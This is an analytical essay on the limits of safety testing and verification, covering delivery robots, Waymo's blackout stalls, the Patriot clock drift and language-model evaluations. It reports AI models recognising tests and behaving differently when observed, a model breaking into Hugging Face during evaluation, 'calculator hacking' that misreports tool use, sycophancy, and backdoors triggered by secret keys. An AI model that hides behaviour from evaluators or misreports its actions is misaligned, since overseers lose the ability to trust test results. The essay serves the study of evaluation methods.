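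Even the form of the question mattered. Gringras put 220 questions to five of the models both as multiple choice and as open questions. The models resisted pleasing the user 53.3% of the time on open questions, compared with 33.7% on multiple choice. GPT-5.2 scored best on multiple choice and Claude Opus 4.6 scored best on open questions. A simple program marked the multiple-choice answers and another language model judged the open ones, so the difference may come partly or wholly from the marking. Whatever the cause, the choice of format could decide whether a model meets a safety requirement to resist pleasing the user in half of all cases, and users will not ask their questions in either test's format.

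### Losing the skill or keeping it for the wrong goal

An error rate doesn't distinguish between a system that can no longer do its task and one that skilfully does something else. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) calls incompetence under new conditions *capability misgeneralization*. *Goal misgeneralization* means competently pursuing an unintended goal that produced the right behaviour during training. If the delivery vehicle can't steer properly in heavy snow, its capability has misgeneralized. If every customer during training had a yellow door, the vehicle may have learned to deliver to yellow doors, and in a new district it would drive competently to the wrong houses.

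The standard example comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). Researchers trained an agent to play a simple video game in which it had to reach a coin that was always at the far end of the level. When they put the coin somewhere else, the agent still avoided the obstacles, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level. Another agent was rewarded for opening chests in levels where keys were scarce. In levels with plenty of keys, it kept collecting them long after it had enough. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) adds to the definition that the system must still be able to achieve the intended goal in the new setting. The first agent could meet this condition, since an agent that can reach the end of the level can usually reach a coin on the way.

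The distinction affects how much harm a shift can do. The simple bound assumed that no loss is greater than 1. If the worst possible loss is L, the bound becomes

risk in use ≤ tested risk + L × TV(P, Q),

and a system that keeps its skills can make L much larger. A vehicle that cannot steer in snow will probably stop or hit something nearby, while one with the wrong goal can carry on all day. It also affects the remedy. A system may plan by predicting the results of its actions and then scoring those results. Better predictions will help if it fails because it predicts badly, but if the scoring is wrong, better predictions make it more effective at reaching the wrong result.

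This evidence was in doubt from the start. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) objected that nobody could yet show conclusively that the systems in these examples had learned a goal, and that in real settings a wrong goal often leads to a loss of capability too, which makes the two hard to separate. The agent in the coin game may simply have learned to move right. More recent cases involve far more skill but do not settle the question. The OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 was plainly competent and did something its evaluators did not want. But it may have been pursuing a high score, which training often rewards, so the incident does not show that a change of conditions turned a good goal into a bad one.

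Many monitors are designed to detect signs of failing skill, such as hesitation, low confidence or collisions. They would miss a vehicle that drives smoothly and confidently to the wrong house, because it shows none of these signs. This is a practical problem whether or not the vehicle can be said to have goals.

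## Whether limited time, energy and inputs make a system unsafe

Even if the delivery vehicle's engineers had described every road correctly and no road ever changed, its computer would have to choose an action before the vehicle reached an obstacle, using only what the camera showed and the charge left in the battery. Under the premise about limits, such a system cannot behave optimally, and Wang concludes from similar limits that nobody can guarantee its safety. Whether this follows depends partly on what "optimally" means.

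### Three standards of rational behaviour

Russell and Subramanian's *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* compares several standards that an agent might meet. A *perfectly rational* agent always takes the action with the highest expected value, given the information it has received. It can be uncertain about the world, but it must work out the best action instantly. The paper concludes that no such agent exists outside trivial environments. A chess program that searched every line of play to the end would find the right move, but it might take 10⁵⁰ times too long and lose on time.

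In *satisficing*, Herbert Simon's alternative, the agent sets an aspiration level in advance and stops searching at the first option that meets it. A satisficing vehicle with 500 possible routes might take the first one it finds that gets the parcel there within ten minutes. For some problems people can calculate the best aspiration level, but Russell and Subramanian object that this leaves the rest of the agent's design fixed, when a different design might do better.

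*Bounded optimality* compares whole programs. Let M be the machine, L the set of all programs that M can run, and E a set of environments with a probability for each. V(l, M, E) is the expected value of what happens when program l runs on M in those environments, including the effects of any delay. The bounded-optimal program is

l* = argmax V(l, M, E), over all l in L,

which means the program in L that makes V as large as possible. Perfect rationality has the same form, except that it also allows behaviour that no program on M could produce in time.

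So the premise is true of perfect rationality but not of bounded optimality, since a machine with limited time can still run the best program available to it. That program may be very hard to find, and running it would not make the machine safe. The best program for E may perform badly in an environment outside E. It may also cause an occasional crash, because V is an average and faster deliveries can outweigh the crash. If each delivery adds 1 to the score and each crash subtracts 1,000, a program that makes 2,000 more deliveries a year and causes one more crash scores higher.

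### A mail sorter with deadlines

Russell and Subramanian's main example is a machine that reads the postcodes on letters and drops each letter into a bin. The machine jams if the next letter arrives before it has dealt with the current one. It has several reading procedures, each with a running time and a probability of choosing the right bin. It runs them one after another on the same letter. When time runs out, it uses the answer from the completed procedure with the highest probability of being right.

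Suppose a machine can run three procedures. The first takes 2 seconds and has a quality of 0.2, the second takes 5 seconds and has a quality of 0.5, and the third takes 7 seconds and has a quality of 0.7. If the machine always has exactly 6 seconds, the best program runs only the second procedure. In general, when the deadline is known, the machine should run only the highest-quality procedure that can finish in time.

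The problem is more interesting when the deadline is unpredictable. Suppose it is equally likely to fall at any moment between 0 and 10 seconds. If the machine runs the procedures in order, it has an answer of quality 0.2 after 2 seconds and one of quality 0.5 after 7 seconds, and it never finishes the third procedure. The expected quality is

0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25.

If it runs only the five-second procedure, it has an answer half the time, and the expected quality is 0.5 × 0.5, also 0.25. The two programs are equally good on average, but the first has no answer for 20% of letters and the second has none for 50%. An engineer who wanted some answer as often as possible would therefore prefer the first.

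For the full mail sorter, Russell and Subramanian add a procedure that takes no time and sends the letter to a reject bin. They also assume that a signal marks the arrival of each new letter, and that the machine can act on its current answer at once. The machine therefore cannot jam, however slow its reading procedures are and however quickly letters arrive. It is still far from perfectly rational, because it misreads some letters and rejects others.

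This guarantee depends on the signal. Russell and Subramanian write that without it the agent is "walking blindfolded towards the utility cliff", and they leave that case aside. A real sorter would also need the signal early enough to move a letter into the reject bin.

They then simulated a sorter that could choose among 40 neural networks, with running times from 1 to 40 seconds. The one-second network read 59% of postcodes correctly, and the five-second network read 99%. When letters arrived every ten seconds on average, the best sequence of networks did about 7% better than the best single network on the same hardware. Making the arrival times more irregular hardly affected how well the sequence did, because a quick answer was ready if the next letter came early. Russell and Subramanian suggest that an agent facing unexpected demands should have a range of default behaviours, from crude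 to sophisticated.

### How hard planning can be

The mail sorter can treat each letter separately, but a vehicle's choice at one junction affects what it can do at the next, and the vehicle never sees the whole situation. Computer scientists represent this with a *partially observable* Markov decision process, in which the agent receives observations that depend on the state but does not see the state itself. A complete plan must specify an action for every possible series of observations. Suppose that a vehicle acts ten times, chooses between two actions each time, and gets one of two sensor readings after each action. It has 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 possible decision points, and so 2¹⁰²³ possible plans, a number with 308 digits.

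A large number of possible plans does not by itself make it hard to find the best one, because an algorithm may not have to check them all. In *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (1987), Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved that an algorithm can find the best plan in polynomial time if the agent can see the state. If the agent cannot see the state and the plan has a limited number of steps, they proved that the problem is PSPACE-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time. Most computer scientists believe that no fast algorithm exists for such problems, though nobody has proved it.

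Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved in *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems* (2003) that when the number of steps is unlimited, no algorithm, however long it runs, can always decide whether some plan reaches a goal with a probability above a given threshold.

These results concern algorithms that must handle every possible case, and the cases a particular vehicle meets may be much easier. Finding the shortest tour through a set of points is also believed to have no fast general algorithm, but by 2006 mathematicians had found a tour of 85,900 points on a computer chip and proved it was the shortest.

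Planners can also use an approximation. If each step counts for 10% less than the one before, everything after the hundredth step makes up less than 0.003% of the total, so the agent can ignore it and plan for a fixed number of steps. This is reasonable for delivery times but less so for safety, because a crash at step 101 would count for almost nothing.

Hardness results about the best plan also don't show that a safe plan is hard to find, since the vehicle could stay parked. Finding a safe plan gets harder when it also has to be useful. These results are about threshold questions such as "Is there a plan that delivers the parcel without a crash at least 99.9% of the time?" Engineers can make the problem easier by accepting a lower standard of delivery, which is usually a smaller loss than accepting a lower standard of safety.

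### A clock that drifted

Limited memory contributed to a military failure during the Gulf War. On 25 February 1991, an Iraqi Scud missile hit an American barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 people, after a Patriot battery meant to shoot down such missiles failed to track it. The US General Accounting Office explained the battery's failure in *Patriot Missile Defense: Software Problem Led to System Failure at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia* (1992).

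When Patriot's radar detected a possible target, the computer predicted where it would be next and searched only that part of the sky. The prediction depended on the time, which the system counted in tenths of a second and converted to seconds in 24-bit registers. One tenth has no exact binary form, just as one third has no exact decimal form, so the computer cut it short. This added an error of about a ten-millionth of a second for every tenth of a second counted. After 8 hours the clock was wrong by 0.03 seconds, which moved the search area by 55 metres. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours. By then the error was 0.34 seconds and the search area was 687 metres out of place, so the system looked for the Scud in the wrong part of the sky.

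The registers had been just as small in every earlier use, but the way people used the system had changed. Its designers meant it to defend against slower aircraft in Europe and to stay at one site for only a few hours before moving. Army officials assumed nobody would run it for more than 8 hours at a time. Data from Israel revealed the drift two weeks before the attack. The Army warned its units about "very long" running times without saying how long that was, and corrected software reached Dhahran the day after the missile hit.

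The case therefore shows that a limit can be harmless in one environment and deadly in another, but not that limited memory rules out a guarantee. Anyone who knew about the rounding could have calculated how long the system could run safely, which the Accounting Office put at about 20 hours. Restarting the computer would have reset the clock to zero, so the Army could have had a sound guarantee with the same registers, as long as crews restarted the system every 8 hours.

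Engineers can plan for limited energy. If a delivery vehicle has a 2-kilowatt-hour battery and its computer uses 200 watts, the battery will be empty after ten hours even if the vehicle never moves. The engineers can reserve enough charge for it to stop and wait for help, but they have to assume how long help will take to arrive, which they can't work out from the battery.

### States that look the same

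Limited input differs from limited time and energy because faster computers and better programs may not help at all. In Russell and Subramanian's notation, an agent in state X receives only the percept f(X), where f describes how its sensors convert the state of the world into data for the program. If f(X₁) = f(X₂), the program receives the same data in both states.

Suppose the vehicle is approaching a closed cardboard box in the road, and a lorry is following too closely. The vehicle has to brake if the box is full of bricks, but has to keep going if the box is empty, because the lorry would hit the vehicle if it braked. The camera shows the same picture in both cases, so any policy, even one that chooses at random, will be wrong at least half the time in one of them, by the same arithmetic as for Hutter's two doors.

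But the 50% applies to the worse of the two states, not to the vehicle's overall record. If 99 boxes in 100 are empty, a vehicle that never brakes for boxes will be wrong about only 1% of them. A perfectly rational agent with the same camera might well do this, and it would hit every box of bricks. An agent can therefore be optimal given its information and still be unsafe, whereas the mail sorter was not optimal but never jammed.

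As with the doors, more information or a safe third option would remove the problem, and engineers can often provide one of these. Radar might distinguish a box of bricks from an empty one, and a vehicle that watches for long enough may see an empty box move in the wind. The vehicle could also let the lorry overtake before any box appears, so that braking would be safe whatever the box contains.

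### When stopping is safe

The step from "not optimal" to "not safe" fails when a simple action is safe in every state that the agent might be in. At 6 m/s, with friction of at least 0.1, the vehicle needs 18.3 metres to stop. If it detects an obstacle 20 metres away, it has 1.7 metres, or a little over a quarter of a second, in which to start braking. The engineers can give that time to an elaborate planning program and have a timer apply the brakes if no answer arrives. However slow the planner is, the vehicle will still stop in time, provided that the timer, the sensor and the brakes work. (If the planner can overrule the timer with a wrong answer, the engineers have to check its answers too.)

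Limited time, energy and inputs are a much stronger reason to think a system is unsafe when the safe action also takes computation. A flying drone that runs out of time to compute its next action cannot just switch off its motors, because it has to find somewhere to land before its battery is empty. A car joining a motorway has to find a gap before the slip road ends. In these cases a shortage of time or energy can lead directly to an accident.

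Stopping can also be dangerous, for example on a railway crossing. Engineers can sometimes solve this by making the vehicle decide earlier whether to stop. If it enters the crossing only when the far side is clear, it can wait safely in front of the rails for as long as it needs. But even a well-chosen stopping place may not stay safe. A vehicle stopped at a junction is a minor nuisance for ten seconds but may hold up an ambulance if it stays for forty minutes.

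### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service there, designs its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. In some cases a car sends a request to a remote human assistant to confirm that it can go, and waits for an answer. Fortune (2025) described cars that stopped with their hazard lights flashing, some in the middle of junctions, where other drivers had to swerve around them.

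In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its vehicles were in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the commission's definition of needing outside help. The car drove on by itself after more than 96% of these stops, and people had to retrieve it after the rest. Waymo said some of the stops had other causes, such as congestion. The cars also crossed more than 7,000 dark signals successfully, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025).

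Waymo's assistants almost certainly received more requests for confirmation than they could handle, at least for a time. The company described a "concentrated spike" in requests and a backlog, and a backlog grows only when requests come in faster than people answer them. It put the surge at about 5 p.m. and suspended the service at about 5:55, but did not say how many requests there were or how long cars waited. At a city hearing in March 2026, it also declined to give its ratio of remote operators to vehicles, according to SFCTA's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*.

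A small excess of requests can cause long waits. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 assistants take 30 seconds over each request, so they can answer 40 a minute. If cars send 50 a minute, the backlog grows by ten a minute. After 55 minutes, 550 cars are waiting, and the next one will wait nearly 14 minutes. This rarely happens on an ordinary day, because cars run into difficulties at different times, but a power cut gives hundreds of cars the same difficulty at once. Testers who sent one car to a junction where the traffic lights were out would have seen it get a prompt answer, and would have had no reason to doubt the design.

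The queue does not explain every blockage. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency filed with the city's emergency services, describes a Waymo car that was blocking traffic when firefighters reached the burning substation at 2:20 p.m., more than two hours before the surge that Waymo described. Firefighters had to move the car themselves.

The later incidents were more serious. A stopped car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another blocked a fire unit on its way to a fire. Dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for emergency crews and were on hold for most of the two and a half hours those calls took. So the people who were supposed to deal with stopped cars also ran short of time. The city had some warning, because dispatchers had called the same hotline five times in June 2025 without getting an effective response.

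Both accounts come from parties with a stake in the outcome. Waymo's representative told the commission that its cars had obstructed emergency crews in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). The city admitted that it could not always separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut. Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) reported that California's two regulators said they were looking into the incident. It also quoted Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road safety regulator, who wanted the government to require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures.

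The case is good evidence that stopping is not always safe, but weaker evidence that limited computing makes systems unsafe. Most of the cars could probably have crossed the junctions without help, since they had crossed thousands of others. They waited for confirmation because Waymo had introduced that step as a precaution during its early deployment, when it had fewer cars. Waiting for permission was a sensible rule for avoiding collisions, but the city also needed its streets to stay passable. The failure therefore came from a gap in the requirements as well as a shortage of human attention.

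Waymo could have calculated the capacity it needed for a large power cut, and its remedies suggest the problem was manageable. It has added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals, so that staff can respond sooner. It can also mark an area as blacked out, which gives the cars more context so that they send fewer requests. This second change relies more on the cars' own decisions at dark junctions, so it reduces the risk from stopped cars but adds some risk that a car will proceed when it shouldn't.

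Neither change covers every reason many cars might stop at once. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) reports that Waymo cars were involved in gridlock again during the 2026 Fourth of July celebrations, and that the mayor afterward asked for statewide standards for major events and emergencies.

### Limits on the verifier

The people and programs that check a system also have limited time and memory. Hasan (2026) claims in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* that they face a further limit that no amount of computing power could remove.

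The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string of bits x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that prints x. A million zeros have very low complexity, because a short program can print them. The results of a million coin tosses almost always have a complexity of about a million bits, because no program much shorter than the list can print them. In Hasan's set-up, x records one action of an AI system, including its input, its output and the policy it should obey. P(x) means that the output obeys the policy. A verifier is a formal theory (a set of axioms and rules) that proves only true statements and whose proofs a computer can list one by one.

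Hasan proves that for every such theory there is a limit beyond which it can never prove the combined statement "P(x) and K(x) > n". The proof works by contradiction:

1. Suppose that the theory can prove such a statement for some very large n.
2. Write a program that lists the theory's proofs until it finds one of a statement of this form, and then prints the x in that statement.
3. This program is short. It needs a fixed number of bits to describe the theory and the search, plus roughly log n bits to state n.
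4. So a program much shorter than n bits prints x, which contradicts K(x) > n.

This reasoning is sound and closely follows a theorem that the mathematician Gregory Chaitin published in 1974. But it does not support Hasan's conclusion that no verifier can certify all the compliant cases above a given complexity. The theorem limits proofs that a case is *both* compliant and complex, whereas a safety engineer only needs to prove that it is compliant.

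Suppose that the first four bits of x give the speed that the vehicle's software requested, from 0 to 15 m/s, the remaining bits record a camera image, and the policy limits the speed to 6 m/s. Seven strings in sixteen comply, which satisfies Hasan's assumption that compliant cases are plentiful, and some of the images are as complex as strings can be. Yet a verifier can certify every compliant case by reading only the first four bits. It cannot prove that the image is complex, but it doesn't need to, because the policy restricts only the speed.

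Hasan recommends attaching a proof of compliance to each output instead of looking for a verifier that covers all outputs. This may be good engineering, but it would not avoid the limit he claims. By his definition, a theory certifies a case when a valid proof of it exists in that theory, so a case the theory cannot certify would have no such proof to attach.

Rice's theorem (1953) implies that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether the program ever produces a forbidden output. This limits verifiers who must judge whatever programs strangers submit, but it matters less to engineers who write their own, because they can choose a program they know how to verify. The theorem also assumes that programs can use unlimited memory. Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, points out that in a theory about a finite set of objects, a computer can in principle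 decide whether any statement is true.

In practice the verifier is much more likely to run out of time. A device with one kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² possible states, a number with more than 2,400 digits, so nobody can check them one at a time. Hibbard notes that equations can sometimes shorten the work. Testing every pair of inputs to a circuit that adds two 64-bit numbers would take far longer than the age of the universe, but engineers can prove the circuit correct by showing that each bit is right if the bits before it are.

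Neural networks have less of this regular structure. Guy Katz and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that verifying even simple properties of a common kind of network is NP-complete, which again means that probably no algorithm is fast in every case. They still verified several properties of networks built to help aircraft avoid collisions. Each network had 300 units that could be on or off, which allows about 10⁹⁰ combinations. Their program ruled out most of these without examining them separately, but it ran out of time on some properties.

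Hibbard expects advanced AI systems to be too complicated for proofs of this kind, and proposes estimating and reducing the risk of failure instead. That gives up certainty, and the estimate still needs an environment model. But a verifier that runs out of time does at least have a simple safe option, which is to withhold the certificate. Engineers who require a certificate will therefore sometimes not deploy a system that is in fact safe.

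## What tests can show about conditions they did not include

Engineers who cannot finish a proof can still run the system many times and count its failures. How much they learn about deployment depends on how they choose the trials. Testing works best when every trial is drawn at random from real use, as the delivery vehicle's 3,000 stops were.

### The rule of three

Suppose that the vehicle fails to stop in time with some unknown probability p, and that one stop does not affect the next. It gets through n stops without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect record, engineers can set this probability to 5%:

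(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

If a system completes n trials without failing, its failure rate p is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. This *rule of three* comes from solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, using the approximations ln(0.05) ≈ −3 and, when p is small, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, credits the rule to a 1983 article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand and applies it to AI. If a language model gives no harmful answer to 520 test questions, its rate of harmful answers to such questions is below 0.57% with 95% confidence.

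The 95% is the chance that the test would catch a design that fails once in 1,000 stops on average, not the probability that the vehicle is safe. Suppose a manufacturer tests 100 such designs for 3,000 stops each. About five will pass without a failure, even though they are as bad as the other 95. A manufacturer who keeps testing new versions until one passes may therefore end up with one that passed by luck.

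The trials also have to be independent. People often write test questions in families that share a template, and a model that answers one question in a family safely will probably answer the others safely too. If the 520 questions came in families of 25, with a correlation of 0.1 between answers in the same family, they would provide only as much information as about 520 ÷ (1 + 24 × 0.1) ≈ 153 independent questions. The bound would rise to roughly 2%.

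A vehicle with a low overall failure rate can still fail often in particular places. If only 30 of the vehicle's 3,000 stops were outside a school, the engineers can be 95% confident only that it fails there less than about one time in ten. Phil Koopman (2025) argued in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, that such "risk hot-spots" matter as well as the net failure rate.

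### Hundreds of millions of miles

Testing takes a very long time when the failures that matter are rare. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock from the research organisation RAND, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety against a benchmark of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. As *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* explains, showing with 95% confidence that a car does no worse would take 275 million miles without a death (3 divided by the death rate per mile). A hundred cars averaging 25 miles an hour, day and night, would need about twelve and a half years.

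Even a car twice as safe as the benchmark would probably fail this test, because it would have only a 22% chance of causing no deaths over that distance. The chance is 5% for a car exactly as safe as the benchmark, which would cause three deaths on average, and 74% for one ten times as safe. Under some of Kalra and Paddock's assumptions, the required distance rises to hundreds of billions of miles.

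At the time, no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles, and Fortune (2016) reported Paddock's view that even 10 million would not support statistical conclusions about safety. By the rule of three, 10 million miles without a death would show only that the death rate was less than about 27 times the benchmark. Driverless taxis have since covered far more miles, but they were carrying paying passengers, and Kalra and Paddock were asking what a company could demonstrate before release.

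Ricky Butler and George Finelli had already made a similar argument about software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). A common target for an airliner's most critical systems is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Showing by testing that a system meets this target would take 3 billion hours without a failure, which is about 340,000 years on one computer or 34 years on 10,000 running at once.

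Butler and Finelli also rejected a popular shortcut, in which separate teams write several versions of a program and the versions check one another. If their failures were unrelated, two programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours would both fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. But programmers tend to make mistakes in the same difficult places, and confirming that failures are unrelated at such low rates would take about as much testing as confirming the original claim. There can still be reason to trust an airliner, because its makers also rely on inspection, analysis and knowledge of how its parts work.

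### Kinds of situation nobody has met

Fair samples can also help engineers estimate how often something completely new will turn up. Suppose that they record n obstacles in normal use and sort them into kinds, and that N₁ of these kinds appear exactly once. The statistician I. J. Good published an estimate in 1953, crediting the idea to Alan Turing, of the probability that the next obstacle will be of a kind not yet seen:

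N₁ / n.

This works because, if the sampling is fair, the next obstacle is in almost the same position as one removed at random from the record. The removed obstacle would have been new to somebody who had seen only the others if it was the only one of its kind, and the proportion of such obstacles in the record is N₁/n.

If 10,000 recorded obstacles include 40 that were the only one of their kind, such as a mattress or an escaped goat, the estimated chance that the next obstacle will be of a new kind is 0.4%. A fleet that meets 500 obstacles a day should then meet about two of a new kind each day. The engineers can work this out without naming any unforeseen obstacle, which helps explain how people can learn how likely they are to be surprised. The estimate also weakens the premise about foresight, because a list of unforeseen obstacles could be endless even if their total probability was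 small.

The estimate depends on how people sort the obstacles. If they treat every breed of dog as a separate kind, more kinds will appear only once and the estimate will rise. If they treat every camera image as its own kind, it will be 100%. The estimate also gives no information about what the vehicle will do when it meets something new, or how much harm might follow.

### A hazard that is rare in tests and common in use

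These methods assume that deployment matches the tests, with no distribution shift. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, studies what happens when a hazard is rare in tests and common in use. Let ε be the probability that a trial includes the hazard, and δ the probability that it is present in use. L is the difference it makes to the system's average loss, on a scale from 0 to 1. A tester runs m random trials and estimates the average loss in deployment. Srivastava proves that, whatever method the tester uses, there is a system for which the expected error is at least

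(δL/4)(1 − ε)ᵐ.

A bound of this kind follows from comparing two vehicles that behave identically except in snow, where only one is safe. With probability (1 − ε)ᵐ, none of the trials includes snow. Both vehicles then produce the same results, so the tester has to give them the same risk estimate. But their true risks differ by at least δL, so the two errors add up to at least δL and average at least δL/2. This argument gives a bound twice as large as Srivastava's, whose proof loses a factor of two.

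Suppose snow appears in one trial in 100,000 but in half of all use, and raises the loss from 0 to 1. Then ε = 0.00001, δ = 0.5 and L = 1. After 10,000 trials, (1 − ε)ᵐ is about 0.905, so the expected error is at least 0.125 × 0.905, or about 0.11. If those trials had been a fair sample of use, seeing no failures would have put the failure rate below 0.0003. The tester would need about 300,000 trials for a 95% chance of seeing snow at least once.

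This is a worst-case result from a single-author preprint, and the author states that it does not imply that typical trained models behave this way. It also assumes that the tester draws trials at random, whereas engineers who think of snow can choose to test the vehicle somewhere snowy.

Srivastava therefore also considers testers who choose each trial based on earlier results. This part of the preprint assumes that a random rule has scattered the hazard among the possible inputs, so that no choice of trial is better than any other. But such a hazard is, on average, just as rare in use as in tests, so the bound shrinks to (εL/4)(1 − mε), or about two in a million with the same numbers.

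The cryptographic part of the preprint describes a case where the hazard is common in use but practically impossible to find in testing. It assumes the existence of *trapdoor* functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse without a secret key. Somebody in the deployment environment uses the key to create inputs that trigger the harmful behaviour. The tester does not have the key and cannot compute the function either. This could describe a deliberately planted backdoor, but it is a poor description of hazards that nobody designs, such as the weather.

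### Systems that recognise a test

A system that can tell a test from real use can hide bad behaviour without a secret key. If it behaves badly only when nothing suggests a test, the probability ε that a test triggers the behaviour is zero. The probability of passing m tests, (1 − ε)ᵐ, is then 1 however large m is, so more tests of the same kind cannot reveal the behaviour. Engineers can add a missing condition such as snow to their tests, but to detect this behaviour they need a test that the system cannot recognise.

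Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, measured how well 12 language models can recognise tests. They asked the models which of 746 transcripts came from tests (413) and which came from real use (333). They scored each model by the probability that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI scored higher than that company's older ones.

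These scores may partly reflect writing style. In one experiment, every model that judged the transcripts rated those written by Claude Opus 4.5 as most like real use. Li and colleagues also asked the models directly about realism, so the scores do not show how often a model would consider it unprompted, or whether it would then behave differently.

Some models write in their reasoning, unprompted, that they may be being tested. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that this evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% in one experimental training run. According to Li and colleagues, Anthropic reported a rise from 20% to 80% over the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. These figures may be too low, because a model can recognise a test without writing that it has.

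There is also evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test. Li and colleagues cite several experiments, including one in Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.7, in which altering a model's internal signals of being tested changed its safety-related behaviour. These interventions were artificial, so they do not show how large the effect is in an ordinary test. A model may behave better because it expects to be judged, or worse because it concludes that nothing in a simulation has real consequences. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that some researchers treat this as an observer effect, in which evaluating a system changes what it does.

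### Making tests resemble real use

Most current tests are easy for a model to recognise. In the OpenAI study *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.2 sorted its own transcripts into tests and real use. It classified at least 98.9% of the transcripts from every group of traditional tests as tests, but only 5.38% of real conversations. Its reasoning suggested that it relied mostly on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions.

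The study's alternative starts from real ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI removes identifying details, cuts each conversation off after one of the user's messages, and has the new model write the next reply. On three measures of evaluation awareness, the rates in these simulations were within 2.6 times those in real use. Explicit reasoning about being in a safety test, one of the three measures, was at least 67 times more common in traditional safety tests than in real use.

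Williams and colleagues then compared the simulations' forecasts with what models did after release. When the rate of a kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulations correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's set of deliberately difficult prompts. For GPT-5.4, however, the forecasts were no more accurate overall than assuming that each kind of misbehaviour would be as common as in the previous model.

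The worst forecast was for a fault called calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of the largest errors seem to have come from differences between the simulated and real software, which OpenAI could narrow. Without those differences, the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5.

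Models that use tools are especially hard to simulate. If the model acts on live systems, the test itself can cause harm, as happened at Hugging Face in July 2026. Williams and colleagues instead had another language model imitate the tools' responses, with access to the relevant code and records of earlier responses. When they asked the same language model to pick the real transcript from a pair, it picked the simulated one 49.5% of the time, so it did no better than guessing.

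Simulation brings testing closer to fair sampling, but the sample still comes from the previous model's conversations. People may use a new model for things they never asked the old one to do. Simulation can also miss very rare failures. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. Even if no failures appeared in a million simulated conversations, that result would be consistent with a failure rate of 3 in a million, or three failures a day for a service with a million conversations a day.

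### How much a clean result is worth

In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review with guidance from more than 100 experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found that tests before release do not reliably show what models can do or how they tend to behave in the real world. Many benchmarks do not measure the ability they are meant to, for instance because a model can find shortcuts to the right answer in a multiple-choice question. Good scores can also hide problems. In one study, language models trained to sound warm made errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories 10 to 30 percentage points more often, yet their benchmark scores were similar to those of more reliable models. Testers also cannot anticipate every way a model might fail, because it has too many possible uses.

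The review also warns that a *red team*, a group that attacks a system to find its faults, may find nothing even when the risk is high. Its results depend on who is in it, what instructions it has, how many rounds of attack it makes, and which tools the model under attack can use. Kaur, who works at APIsec Research Labs, puts numbers on this problem. Her July 2026 paper gives three conditions that a test must meet before people can use it to predict behaviour in deployment:

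- *Statistical sufficiency.* There are enough trials to distinguish a real difference from chance.
- *Distributional validity.* The test inputs represent the inputs in deployment.
- *Structural generalization.* The system passes because it avoids the harm in general, and not because it has learned to handle those particular questions.

To calculate how many trials are enough, Kaur compares two possibilities: the model gives harmful answers at some worrying rate p, or at half that rate. If it answers n questions without harm, the odds in favour of the worrying rate are multiplied by

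[(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]ⁿ.

For the 520 questions in AdvBench, a widely used benchmark, this is about 0.07 if p is 1%, so a clean result makes the worrying rate much less plausible. If p is 0.1%, it is 0.77, so a clean result barely changes how plausible that rate is.

| Worrying rate of harmful answers | Clean answers needed to cut the odds tenfold | Chance that a model with this rate passes all 520 questions |
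|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 458 | 0.5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4,602 | 59.4% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 46,049 | 94.9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 460,514 | 99.5% |

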